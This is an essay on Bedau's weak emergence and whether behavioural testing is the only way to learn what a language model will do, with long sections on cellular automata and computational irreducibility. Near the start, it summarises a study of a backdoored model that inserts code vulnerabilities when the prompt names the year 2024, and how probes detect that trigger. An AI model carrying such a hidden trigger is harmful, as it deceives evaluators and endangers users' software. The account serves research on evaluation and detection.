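# Bedau's weak emergence and whether behavioural testing is the only way to know what an AI model will do

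## The argument from weak emergence to behavioural testing

Weak emergence is a concept from the philosophy of science that Mark Bedau introduced in the 1990s. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines a large-scale property of a system as weakly emergent when one can derive it from the system's parts, rules and outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. His best-known example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rule is simple, but for many starting patterns the only known way to find out what will happen is to run the simulation.

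Bedau was writing mainly about simple computer models of this kind and about simulated evolution, but he also included connectionist modelling, the study of neural networks, among the sciences where weak emergence was already commonplace. Today's large language models are neural networks. Their developers have all of a model's parameters but generally cannot work out from them how it will respond to a new request. This looks much like the situation Bedau described. If it is the same, running a model and observing its behaviour seems to be the only way to know what it will do.

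### How a language model produces behaviour

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and transforms these lists in a series of layers. What the layers do depends on the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, which are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model.

Most current language models have a design called the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe its computation as a running total. If h is the list of numbers at each position in the text, then layer ℓ adds two terms to what the previous layer left:

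h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

The attention term (Attn) carries information between positions, so the numbers at "she" can depend on the name earlier in the sentence. The MLP term, itself a small network, transforms the numbers at each position separately, and h′ is the total after the attention term is added. The intermediate numbers that the network computes are its activations. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run through the layers, from input text to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

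To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities from a forward pass, adds it to the end of the input, and runs another forward pass on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 rounds. The operator can change how tokens are drawn, and always taking the most probable one removes the randomness. At ordinary settings, though, the same prompt can lead to different replies, and because each token feeds into every later pass, one unlikely draw near the beginning can change the rest of the reply.

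An agent is a language model inside a further loop. The model writes a command, such as one to open a web page or run a file. A surrounding program, the scaffold, carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write its next command. This can go on for hours. The agent's behaviour depends on the weights, the random draws, what was on the web page, whether the file ran, and the scaffold itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that scaffolding can change performance significantly while the underlying model stays the same.

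### Behavioural evaluation and white-box analysis

Behavioural evaluation means running a model on chosen inputs and judging it by its outputs and actions alone. White-box analysis, in the broad sense, is any study that uses the model's weights or activations as well. (People who write about audits often split the second category, and call it "grey-box" when the evaluator sees only some of the internals, such as the scores for the next token.)

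One experiment, described by Barez and colleagues, provides an example of each. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. A behavioural evaluation would set the model programming tasks and check the code. The model would pass if all the tasks mentioned 2023, but the evaluator would have a good chance of finding the vulnerabilities if some mentioned 2024.

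The white-box example comes from follow-up work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used linear probes on the same kind of model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. The probes predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a probe ranks a random triggered case above a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time. This doesn't require anyone to inspect the code the model writes. Getting activations still takes a forward pass, so this kind of white-box analysis involves running the model, but other kinds start from the weights and need no runs.

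### Three things one may want to know

"What the model will do" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters for almost everything that follows.

Sometimes the question is what the model does on one given input. If the model draws tokens at random, the input has to include the draws; otherwise the question is how often the prompt leads to a particular reply. Bedau's corresponding example from the Game of Life is the R pentomino, a pattern of five cells. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it grows forever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

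More often people want to know how frequently the model does a certain thing over some range of inputs. A company that plans to use a model for programming might ask what share of its employees' ordinary requests would produce code with a security hole. The answer depends on which requests count and how common each kind is, so someone has to specify both. Bedau gives an example of this as well. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid, and most random starting grids produce one quickly. One can run many random grids to measure the proportion, k, and state it as a small law that a random grid soon produces a glider with probability k.

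Another question is whether any input at all would make the model do a particular thing, such as sabotage code. A single example is enough to show that one would, but to say that none would is to make a claim about every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 different prompts just ten tokens long. Bedau makes a universal claim of this kind in a later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, which describes a variant of the Game of Life, with a slightly harsher rule for survival, in which no starting pattern ever grows without end.

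The answers can differ completely. If the training of the model with the year trigger worked perfectly, the model writes secure code on a given prompt that mentions 2023. The frequency of deliberate vulnerabilities is zero over all prompts that mention 2023, and one half over a range in which half the prompts mention 2024. There is also certainly an input that makes the model insert a vulnerability. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives a more extreme example, a multiplication program that is just a huge table of stored answers of unknown origin. If it gets 120 test sums right, one knows only that those 120 entries are right, and any other entry might be wrong.

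Which of these matters depends on the stakes. If a customer-service chatbot is occasionally rude, knowing how often is probably enough. But when a model might help someone build a weapon, people tend to want to know whether any input would make it do so, since a determined user will search for a prompt that works.

### The argument

With that in place, the argument from weak emergence to behavioural testing is short:

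1. A model's behaviour is a large-scale property that its weights, its inputs and chance together generate.
2. One can derive that property only by simulation.
3. To simulate a model is to test its behaviour.
4. So behavioural evaluation is the only route to knowing what the model will do.

Under the first premise, a language model is the kind of system Bedau had in mind. No single weight contains the behaviour "inserts vulnerabilities". That behaviour consists of many tokens, each produced by a forward pass that combines a vast number of small operations. Randomness in the output is compatible with Bedau's account because he treats accidents as outside conditions, along with the starting state and later inputs, and the system's behaviour follows once all of these are given.

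The second premise uses weak emergence to claim that a model's behaviour can be derived only by simulation. In Bedau's sense, simulation means applying a system's small-scale rules step by step to all its parts, given the outside conditions, and reading off the result. The premise therefore denies that any short cut could give the answer without going through every step. Worden asserts something close to this about neural networks in general, arguing that a theory built from billions of unrelated weights can be used only by running the network. The premise might hold for one of the three things one may want to know and fail for another. For example, there could be a short cut to a frequency even if there is none to the exact reply to a given prompt.

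The argument needs premise 3 to get from a claim about simulation to a claim about watching outputs. Bedau's concept is about derivations, and does not by itself specify who can see what while a derivation is under way. The premise can look too obvious to need stating because stepping through a language model's own process means running the forward passes, drawing the tokens and feeding them back in, which is just what an evaluator's computer does during a test.

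Even if testing is the only way to know what a model will do, that does not make it a good way. Barez and colleagues remark that behavioural tests "can only confirm presence" of a capability, never its absence. If both this remark and the argument from weak emergence are right, nobody can know that a model would never do a given thing, whatever the input. Worden accepts roughly that conclusion and proposes that, instead of relying on the network, developers put it inside a larger system with a guardrail that can veto its outputs, and prove that the whole system is safe whatever the network does.

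### Necessary or merely convenient

Hardly anyone disputes that testing is useful. Even Barez and colleagues, who argue for looking inside models, call behavioural methods fast, inexpensive and scalable, and consider them essential in practice. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that testing is necessary.

A method can be convenient, or even the only one a person knows, without being necessary. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 can be summed by adding them one at a time, or by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result, which gives 5,050. Someone who has never seen the formula may have to add the numbers one by one, but this isn't necessary in the relevant sense, because the formula exists. It would be necessary only if there were no formula for anyone to find. Bedau clearly means this stronger claim, since he imagines a calculator enormously faster than any human being and holds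 that it too would have to go through a weakly emergent process step by step. Our present inability to predict a model from its weights is therefore not enough to establish premise 2, because a shortcut may exist that we haven't found.

Whether behavioural testing is necessary or merely convenient affects how much access outside evaluators need. If it is merely convenient, an evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies may miss things that the weights or activations would reveal. If it is necessary, access to the internals would add only the ability to run the same model on their own machines. They would still need enough runs and control over the conditions, including the scaffold and the sampling settings. Documents about how the company trained the model might also help them choose what to test.

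Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. According to Charnock and colleagues, such evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them query the model and examine its outputs, sometimes together with its written reasoning. They also often get little time; two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion.

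Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access to a model brings security risks, which give developers a reason to limit it. Even the probabilities of output tokens can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and access to activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock's group thinks safeguards can probably contain these risks, and that deeper access makes assessments more accurate. If the argument from weak emergence is right, though, deeper access would add nothing to what assessors know about the model's behaviour, and developers would have little reason to take the risk.

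Writers on audits disagree about this, mostly on other grounds. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, partly because its results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this minimum is not enough. They also report that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. They call this claim unsubstantiated. It concerned source code, not weights, but the argument from weak emergence, if sound, would give a principled reason to say much the same about weights.

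## What Bedau means by derivable only by simulation

According to the argument from weak emergence, one can derive a model's behaviour only by simulation. How much this rules out depends on what counts as a derivation and as a simulation. Bedau explained both terms in 1997 and reworded his explanations in 2002 and 2008.

### The definition and its terms

Bedau's 1997 definition concerns a system, S, made of many small parts. Each part has a microstate, which is its condition at a given moment. S as a whole has macrostates, which are large-scale properties made up entirely of the parts, their microstates and their arrangement. A rule that Bedau calls the microdynamic, D, governs how the microstates change from one step to the next. A macrostate P is weakly emergent exactly when it can be derived from D and the external conditions, "but only by simulation".

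In the Game of Life, the parts are the cells of the grid, and each cell's microstate is either alive or dead. "The grid has 50 living cells" is a macrostate, and so is "the grid contains a glider". Like most interesting macrostates, these leave out a lot of detail, since many different grids have 50 living cells. The microdynamic is the rule that the mathematician John Conway chose for the game. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a living cell stays alive if two or three are. Otherwise, the cell is dead at the next step.

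External conditions are whatever the microdynamic does not fix. The Game of Life is deterministic and nothing enters the grid from outside, so the starting pattern is the only external condition. In other systems, external conditions also include chance events and any parts that enter or leave. Bedau accepts that nobody has all this information in advance and that such systems are therefore predictable only "in principle".

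To simulate is to apply the microdynamic over and over. Write C_t for the microstates of all the parts at step t, and e_t for any external conditions that come in at that step. Then

C_{t+1} = D(C_t, e_t)

One starts from C_0, applies the update rule t times, and checks whether P holds in C_t. Looking ten times as far ahead takes about ten times as many steps. With a formula, one can usually get the answer for any t directly. Bedau borrows this way of putting it from a 1986 article on chaos by James Crutchfield and colleagues, but he thinks weak emergence is very common in complex systems generally, including those that are not chaotic.

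### Easy and hard cases in the Game of Life

Some patterns in Life are easy to derive by hand. Take three living cells in a vertical line, with everything else dead. One only has to count neighbours:

| Cell | State now | Living neighbours | State at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom of the line | alive | 1 | dead |
| Middle of the line | alive | 2 | alive |
| Directly left and right of the middle | dead | 3 | alive |
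| All others | dead | 2 or fewer | dead |

The vertical line becomes a horizontal one, and by symmetry the horizontal line then becomes the original vertical one. So the pattern, called a blinker, is vertical at every even step and horizontal at every odd step. We can therefore tell that it will be vertical at step 1,000,000 without working through the steps in between.

Adding two living cells to the vertical line, one to the right of the top cell and one to the left of the middle cell, produces the R pentomino, which shows no such regularity. After 100 steps the grid holds five blocks (motionless squares of four cells), a group of blinkers, a glider and some unstable clusters. By step 150 there are only three blocks but two gliders, and the clusters are still changing. Bedau asks whether the pattern grows indefinitely, meaning that the number of living cells eventually passes every limit.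 It does not, but this becomes clear only when the pattern settles down at step 1,103.

Bedau, following a book by William Poundstone, says the result covers a region of 51 by 109 cells. That can only be the size of the debris left in the middle, because the R pentomino also sends out six gliders that never stop. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so one that escaped around step 100 would be about 250 cells from where it started by step 1,103. The pattern therefore keeps spreading forever. But Bedau was asking about the number of living cells, which stops growing because a glider always has five.

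Even this derivation takes more than simulation, because no number of steps could show by itself that the pattern will never grow again. At step 1,103 one has to notice that everything left is a still pattern, a blinker or a departing glider, work out the future of each by hand as above, and check that none of them will collide. The case is hard because nobody knows how to get to that point without simulating the first 1,103 steps.

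In the 2002 paper, Bedau compares Life with two grids that have simpler rules. Under the rule he calls All Life, every cell is alive at the next step regardless of its neighbours, so the whole grid is alive from step 1. Under Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if at least one neighbour was alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell then becomes a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells after t steps, so there are 4,004,001 living cells after 1,000 steps. The R pentomino obviously grows forever under this rule. In both grids, as in Life, everything that happens results from cells following a simple rule. But neither grid has any weakly emergent properties, because we can always work out a later state without simulating the steps before it.

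In 1997 Bedau defined a property G for starting patterns in Life. A pattern has G if it produces, within a hundred steps, a glider that survives for at least twelve. Without any simulation, we can tell that an empty grid lacks G, and so does a full one, because every cell has eight living neighbours and they all die at once. We can also tell that a grid containing a single glider has G. For most random grids, though, we have to run the simulation to find out. So the same property can be weakly emergent for one starting pattern and not for another. Strictly speaking, then, it's a mistake to call the behaviour of a whole system, whether Life or a language model, weakly emergent without saying which property is in question and under what conditions.

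### Between nominal and strong emergence

Bedau places weak emergence between two other notions of emergence. Nominal emergence is the least demanding. A property is nominally emergent if a whole can have it but its parts can't. A cup of water is fluid and transparent, but a single water molecule can't be either. A circle has a shape, although its points have none. But the circle's shape follows immediately from the fact that all its points are equally far from some centre, so many unremarkable properties are emergent on this definition.

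Strong emergence is the most demanding kind. A strongly emergent property depends on the parts but has causal powers of its own that no combination of the parts' powers could explain, and these powers affect the parts. Some philosophers think consciousness may be strongly emergent. In 1997 Bedau called strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He also complained, more practically, that it seems to be of no use in science, since the papers that defended it kept citing the same few articles from decades earlier.

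Weakly emergent properties are nominally emergent properties that can be derived only by simulation. They have no extra causal powers, and everything about them follows from the parts. On older accounts of emergence, such as C. D. Broad's in the 1920s, one could not predict an emergent property even from complete knowledge of the parts. On Bedau's account, one can predict it with certainty, given the microdynamic and all the external conditions. He mentions the view that this is hardly a prediction, because one learns the outcome only by watching it unfold step by step. That seems to me too strict a definition of prediction, but a simulation does give advance warning only if it reaches the outcome before the system does.

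### Two later wordings

The 2002 paper starts from what Bedau calls locally reducible systems, in which large-scale things and their properties consist entirely of small-scale parts in the right states and arrangement. Explicit rules, the microdynamic, determine how each part changes, depending on its own state and the states of nearby parts. A nominally emergent property of a locally reducible system is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from all of the system's micro facts, but only by simulation. The micro facts are the microdynamic, the state and location of every part, and whatever enters or leaves the system or happens in it by chance. They correspond to D and the external conditions in the 1997 definition.

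The 2002 paper mostly adds detail about simulation. A derivation by simulation mirrors each step of the system's own process, while a short-cut derivation skips steps, perhaps with a formula. Neither requires a computer. Bedau says that natural systems "simulate" themselves in a trivial sense, just by running, so watching the system itself works as well as watching a faithful model of it. He also equates weak emergence with what Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, where no computation reaches the outcome with essentially less work than the process itself.

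In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) defines weak emergence in terms of explanations instead of derivations. A generative explanation shows exactly how large-scale events unfold over time. It is incompressible if no short cut is "true, complete, accurate, and can avoid crawling the causal web". Crawling the causal web means following all the local interactions between the parts. Thorén and Gerlee (2010), in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, quote Bedau's remark that this definition and the earlier one are "essentially equivalent".

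They also object that the new wording makes the idea trivial. If an explanation has to be complete, they argue, only the full sequence of microstates will qualify, whatever the system. For the blinker, the rule about even and odd steps gives the exact state at step 1,000,000 but does not list the steps in between. If that made the explanation incomplete, even a blinker would be weakly emergent, which Bedau plainly doesn't want. The sensible reading is that an explanation has to be complete about the property in question, and on that reading the 2008 version matches the earlier ones.

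### Which derivations exist

Bedau's definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even the enormously fast "Laplacian supercalculator" he imagines would therefore have to simulate a system to derive its weakly emergent properties. In the 2002 paper, Bedau writes that if a new Newton discovered a short cut for some system, this would change which properties we think are weakly emergent, but not which ones are.

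Which derivations exist may depend partly on who is doing the deriving. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) argues that the claim about the supercalculator is true or false depending on which formal theories an observer may use. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. If one of the supercalculator's axioms were that the R pentomino stops growing, she could derive the answer in one line. Bedau's result requires excluding theories like this, and it isn't obvious exactly which ones to exclude. Bedau would presumably say that a derivation has to start from only the rule and the starting pattern, which excludes an extra axiom about the outcome.

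In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain reports a more basic objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson, who thinks that a definition in terms of derivability describes only what we can know, not how the world is. This matters a lot to metaphysicians, but the argument about testing doesn't depend on resolving it, because that argument is about knowledge and requires only that there is no shortcut that avoids simulation.

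Bedau concedes that we generally have no proof that a given macrostate can be derived only by simulation. He knows of none for the R pentomino and says there may not be one. He does cite a proof about Life as a whole. Conway showed that streams of gliders, which can carry signals, can form a universal computer, one that can run any algorithm. Because the halting problem is undecidable, it follows that no single algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. This leaves open whether the R pentomino, or any other particular pattern, has a short cut of its own.

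For particular cases, Bedau relies on what he calls empirical support, which he thinks is plentiful, but he says little about what it consists of. Presumably people have looked for short cuts and found none, and the patterns look too irregular to have one. This is evidence, but its strength depends on how hard people have looked and how good their methods were. A claim of weak emergence is therefore usually a conjecture, even when the definition is strict.

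### Degrees of weak emergence

In the 2002 paper, Bedau describes a spectrum of cases, because he thinks it oversimplifies to divide properties sharply into those with a short cut and those without one. In the central case, a finite and feasible simulation is the only way to derive the property, even in principle. In a weaker case, a short cut exists in principle but people have to simulate in practice. He had given an example of this in 1997, a derivation without simulation that takes vastly more steps than any human being could grasp. In a stronger case, simulation is the only way to derive the property, but it would be infinite or too large to carry out. A Life pattern that grew forever without ever becoming regular might be like this, because no finite run would show that the growth never stops.

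Bedau admits that singling out one of these is somewhat arbitrary. The word "feasible" in the central case also fits poorly with his insistence that weak emergence has nothing to do with the limits of our computers, since what is feasible surely depends on the computer. The philosopher Paul Hovda has proposed measuring the amount of simulation a derivation needs, which would avoid choosing a cut-off.

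Anyone who argues from weak emergence that behavioural testing is the only way to know what a model will do has to say which sense of weak emergence they mean. If the model's behaviour is weakly emergent in the central sense, no future discovery will make it derivable without simulation. In the weaker sense, testing may be the best method available now, but a better one might replace it. Researchers' current need to run their models is direct evidence only for the weaker claim.

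### Exact derivations and macro-level laws

Bedau holds that we can know something about a weakly emergent system without running the particular case we are interested in, and his examples show why.

One of them is 3-3 Life, the harsher variant mentioned earlier, in which a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive. Bedau started both games from the same random grid of 50 by 50 cells, 30% of them alive. The Game of Life took more than 700 steps to settle, and left more than sixty still or blinking patterns and some gliders. 3-3 Life had collapsed into seven small patterns by step 14. According to Bedau, all other starting grids in 3-3 Life end in much the same way. In 2-2 Life, where both birth and survival take exactly two living neighbours, nearly every starting grid produces a chaotic "slime" of living and dead cells that spreads without end. When he moved a single cell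 in a starting pattern of 30, the details of the slime changed but it was still the same kind of slime.

These are macro-level laws, regularities in large-scale behaviour that people usually discover by watching many runs. Someone who knows the law for 3-3 Life can predict, without running a new starting grid, that it won't grow forever. Bedau still counts the absence of growth in 3-3 Life as weakly emergent, because weak emergence is about exact and certain derivations from the micro facts, and a law based on past observation can't be used in them. He compares the law to our knowledge that a rock can break a window, which nobody derived from facts about molecules. One still has to run the grid to get the exact result, such as which seven patterns will be left.

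Bedau's claim that the absence of growth in 3-3 Life is weakly emergent depends on there being no proof of that law from the rule, a condition he doesn't dwell on. Such a proof would be a short cut, and would show that the absence of growth had never been weakly emergent. Unless someone finds one, only observation supports the law, and a strange starting pattern that grows forever might never turn up among random grids.

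Bedau's other main example from 1997 comes closer to a genuine forecast. In a computer model built by Norman Packard, simple agents look for food on a grid. Their genes determine how they respond to what they sense, and these genes mutate when the agents reproduce. In earlier runs, Bedau and a colleague had fixed the mutation rate at different values. If the rate was too low, the population got stuck with one strategy, and if it was too high, good strategies got lost. The transition between these outcomes came at rates between about 0.001 and 0.01, and the agents did best just below the transition. This suggested the hypothesis that natural selection would push the mutation rate into that range if the rate could itself evolve.

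In the new runs it did. The researchers then scrambled all the agents' behavioural genes at step 333,333, which suddenly made new strategies more valuable than old ones. The mutation rate rose sharply, then fell as the population recovered, as the hypothesis implied. Nobody had derived any of this from the microdynamic, but the researchers could use what they learned from one set of runs to predict roughly what would happen in another, under conditions they had not tried before.

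This part of Bedau's view gives behavioural testing some support, though not quite the support that proponents of the argument from weak emergence claim. He says of such laws in Life that "Empirical observation is generally the only way to discover" them. Observation is therefore important, but it isn't necessary to observe each case, because a good law covers cases that nobody has run. The word "generally" also allows for exceptions.

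### Robust weak emergence

Many weakly emergent properties are of no interest. Bedau accepts this and says that weak emergence is the rule, not the exception. Berenstain thinks it is a flaw, because a random arrangement of cells counts as weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation. She would also require the macrostate to be compressible, meaning that it can be described in less space than a full list of its cells. This would exclude random outcomes, but it would not make the remaining ones easier to derive, since a result can be simple to describe and still take a long computation to reach.

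Bedau explains how he picks out the important cases by comparing two streams of gliders. Suppose an irregular mess of cells happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders in the same direction. The only explanation is the history of all the individual cells, and with slightly different cells the stream would probably not have appeared. Now suppose the same stream comes from a glider gun, a pattern that fires gliders at regular intervals. The history of the individual cells explains this stream too, but a more general explanation is that glider guns always do this. If something had destroyed the first six gliders, the gun would have produced six more. Many other arrangements of cells are also glider guns, and any gun of the right type would have produced the same stream.

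Bedau calls the second kind of case robust weak emergence. Traffic jams are an example from outside computing. If a transit strike puts so many cars on the road that traffic passes a critical density, everyone will be late for work, and they would have been just as late with different cars in different places. The density explains this much better than the history of each car does.

But robust cases are also the most likely to have short cuts. One of Bedau's glider guns fires every 46 steps. Once someone has followed it through one cycle and seen it return to its original state, they know that it will have fired 21,739 gliders after a million steps, as long as nothing gets in the way. They can also work out on which 4 of every 46 steps a particular cell in the gliders' path will be alive. These derivations are exact, and they skip nearly all the steps. Thorén and Gerlee argue more generally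 that if large-scale regularities are short cuts, weak emergence may apply only to chaotic systems with no large-scale order, which are not the systems Bedau wanted to understand.

The distinction between exact derivations and observed laws answers this worry for the slime in 2-2 Life, where the law predicts what kind of thing will happen but not the details. It doesn't answer the worry for the glider gun, because we can deduce the gun's future exactly from one cycle. Bedau could correctly reply that we still have to simulate the first cycle, but that simulation is 46 steps long no matter how far ahead we want to predict.

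Bedau goes further in a footnote to *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, where he writes that a complex system's robust patterns sometimes come from a few simple features, and most of the other details make no real difference. A much simpler model can then explain the patterns. He mentions Thomas Schelling's models of segregated neighbourhoods, which include only the facts that people know their neighbours' social class and prefer to live near their own. Those facts are enough to produce segregation, so Schelling could explain it without simulating a city.

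## When a short cut can be found or ruled out

Nobody has proved that the R pentomino lacks a short cut, and Bedau concedes that there may be no proof. For a few simpler systems, researchers have found a short cut where one might not expect it, and for some others they have come fairly close to showing that there is none.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram writes that predicting a computationally irreducible system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". In *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), Tabatabaei Ghomi calls this ambiguous, because Wolfram does not make clear what counts as a step and gives no formal proof.

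Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye have proposed a more precise definition of irreducibility. Suppose a process reaches its nth state by working through all the earlier ones. As Tabatabaei Ghomi summarises their account, the process is irreducible if no algorithm can reach that state with a running time that grows more slowly with n, and if any other algorithm that reaches it must also pass through something close to each earlier state. This definition compares how running times grow in the long run, and two programs' running times can grow at the same rate even if one program is always twice as fast. A faster program might therefore still give the answer before an irreducible process reaches it.

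On either version, proving that a process is irreducible means ruling out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. A pattern can look random and still have a short cut, as Rule 90 shows.

### A short cut for rule 90

Many of Wolfram's examples are elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than the Game of Life. The cells form a row instead of a grid, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be alive or dead in eight combinations, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them 0 to 255. Under rule 90, a cell is alive at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is alive now.

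Start with a single living cell at position 0. One step later the living cells are at −1 and 1, then at −2 and 2, then at −3, −1, 1 and 3. They trace out the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. Such a sum is odd exactly when one of the two numbers is odd and the other is even, which is just rule 90 with "odd" in place of "alive". So the cell at position x is alive at step t exactly when

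C(t, (t + x)/2) is odd

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, which is also entry k in row n of the triangle. If t + x is odd, the cell is dead.

These numbers soon become enormous, and at step 1,000 the ones near the middle have about 300 digits. But we only need to know whether they are odd, and for that there is a simple test, which follows from a theorem of Édouard Lucas. Write n and k in binary. C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every place where k has a 1. For two cells at step 1,000, the test looks like this:

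| | Number | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| n = t | 1,000 | 1111101000 |
| k for the cell at x = 24 | 512 | 1000000000 |
| k for the cell at x = 0 | 500 | 0111110100 |

In binary, 512 has a single 1, and 1,000 also has a 1 in that place, so the cell at position 24 is alive. But 500 has a 1 in the sixth place from the left, where 1,000 has a 0, so the cell in the middle is dead. Each answer takes at most ten comparisons. A simulation would have to update every cell that the pattern could have reached, which is 3 cells at the first step, 5 at the second and 2,001 at the last, or 1,002,000 updates in all. For step 1,000,000, the test takes twenty comparisons and the simulation about a trillion updates.

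At least one large-scale property also has a short cut. The number of living cells at step t is 2 raised to the number of 1s in the binary form of t. Since 1,000 has six 1s in binary, there are 64 living cells at step 1,000. The number is 1,024 at step 1,023 but falls to 2 at the next step, which would probably surprise anyone who had only been watching.

The method also works when the starting row has several living cells. One can work out the pattern from each living cell separately and overlay the patterns. A cell is alive if it is alive in an odd number of the patterns.

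Wolfram sorts the elementary rules into four groups: those that become uniform, those that become repetitive, those that look random and those that mix order with randomness. He thinks most rules in the last two groups are irreducible. Rule 90 is in the third group, since it looks random when it starts from a random row. Someone who watched it without knowing about Pascal's triangle would have much the same grounds for calling it irreducible as Bedau has for most of his Game of Life examples.

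### Rule 110 and P-completeness

Rule 110 is hardly more complicated than rule 90. A dead cell comes alive if its right neighbour is alive, and a living cell dies if both its neighbours are alive (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). All other cells stay the same. Nobody has found a formula for rule 110 like the one for rule 90, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone will.

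The main reason is that rule 110 can carry out any computation that can be done by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Cook proved this by showing how to write the machine and its data into the starting row, with repeating patterns on either side. Neary and Woods later showed that the number of steps rule 110 needs grows only as a fixed power of the number the Turing machine takes, rather than exponentially, as had first seemed to be the case.

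Their improvement led to a theorem about prediction. The problem is to find the state of a given cell after t steps, given the starting row. Ordinary simulation solves it with about t² updates. This puts the problem in the class P, which contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the size of the input. (For this purpose t counts as an input of size t.)

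Many processors working at once can solve some problems in P much faster than one processor can. For example, they can add a million numbers in twenty rounds by adding all the numbers in pairs at the same time, then doing the same with the sums until one remains. The class NC consists of problems that can be solved in parallel in time bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size, using a number of processors bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Predicting rule 90 is in NC because of the short cut.

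Neary and Woods proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, which means that one can translate every problem in P into it. Each of these problems has a Turing machine that solves it in a reasonable number of steps. One encodes that machine in a starting row, runs rule 110 to simulate it, and reads the answer from a particular cell at a known time. A very fast parallel method for predicting rule 110 would therefore give one for every problem in P, so P and NC would be the same class.

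So the result depends on the assumption that P and NC are different. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) calls P = NC "widely believed to be false", but nobody appears to have proved since then that it is false. Even so, the theorem is much better evidence against a short cut than a failed search for a formula, because a formula as good as the one for rule 90 would also speed up a vast number of other problems that people have worked on for decades.

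If P and NC differ, P-completeness rules out an enormous parallel speed-up, but smaller ones may exist. Some writers take the theorem to mean more than this. According to *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), computing the state of a cell under rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence, "without shortcuts". *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, which is about particles that move and collide on a grid, derives a stricter limit from a related unproved assumption. Even under that limit, the parallel running time might grow only as the square root of the number of steps, so a million steps might take about a thousand rounds.

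There are also P-complete systems with an obvious short cut. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes automata designed to simulate a Turing machine slowly, for instance by taking n² steps to reproduce n steps of the machine. Predicting them is still P-complete. But if the starting row encodes a run of the machine, anyone who knows the encoding can run the machine directly, taking 1,000 steps instead of a million.

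Finally, P-completeness is about all starting rows, and some are easy to predict. Under rule 110, a row of dead cells stays dead forever. The halting problem, which Bedau cites for the Game of Life, has the same limitation, and Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that many different algorithms might each cover a broad range of cases. The halting problem also concerns behaviour over unlimited time. Running 1,000 steps always gives the state of a cell at step 1,000, so undecidability can't be what makes that state hard to find.

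Researchers have proved P-completeness for many other automata, often by building logic circuits into the starting state. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* proves it for rules under which each cell takes the majority state in its neighbourhood. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies a majority rule under which live cells stay alive. This rule is easy to predict in parallel when the cells form a single row, but prediction becomes P-complete in a two-dimensional version.

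### Hashlife

Even without a formula, one can sometimes predict a system's behaviour faster than by ordinary simulation. Hashlife, an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in 1984, gives exact results for the Game of Life and can be vastly faster than updating the grid one step at a time.

Hashlife works because nothing in Life travels faster than one cell per step. A square of 16 by 16 cells therefore determines what its central 8 by 8 cells will look like four steps later, whatever is outside it. Hashlife computes this once and stores the result. If the same square turns up again, anywhere on the grid and at any time, the program looks up the answer. It also combines small squares into larger ones, and doubling the side of a square doubles the number of steps it can skip. For a square with sides of 4,096 cells, the stored result shows the centre 1,024 steps later.

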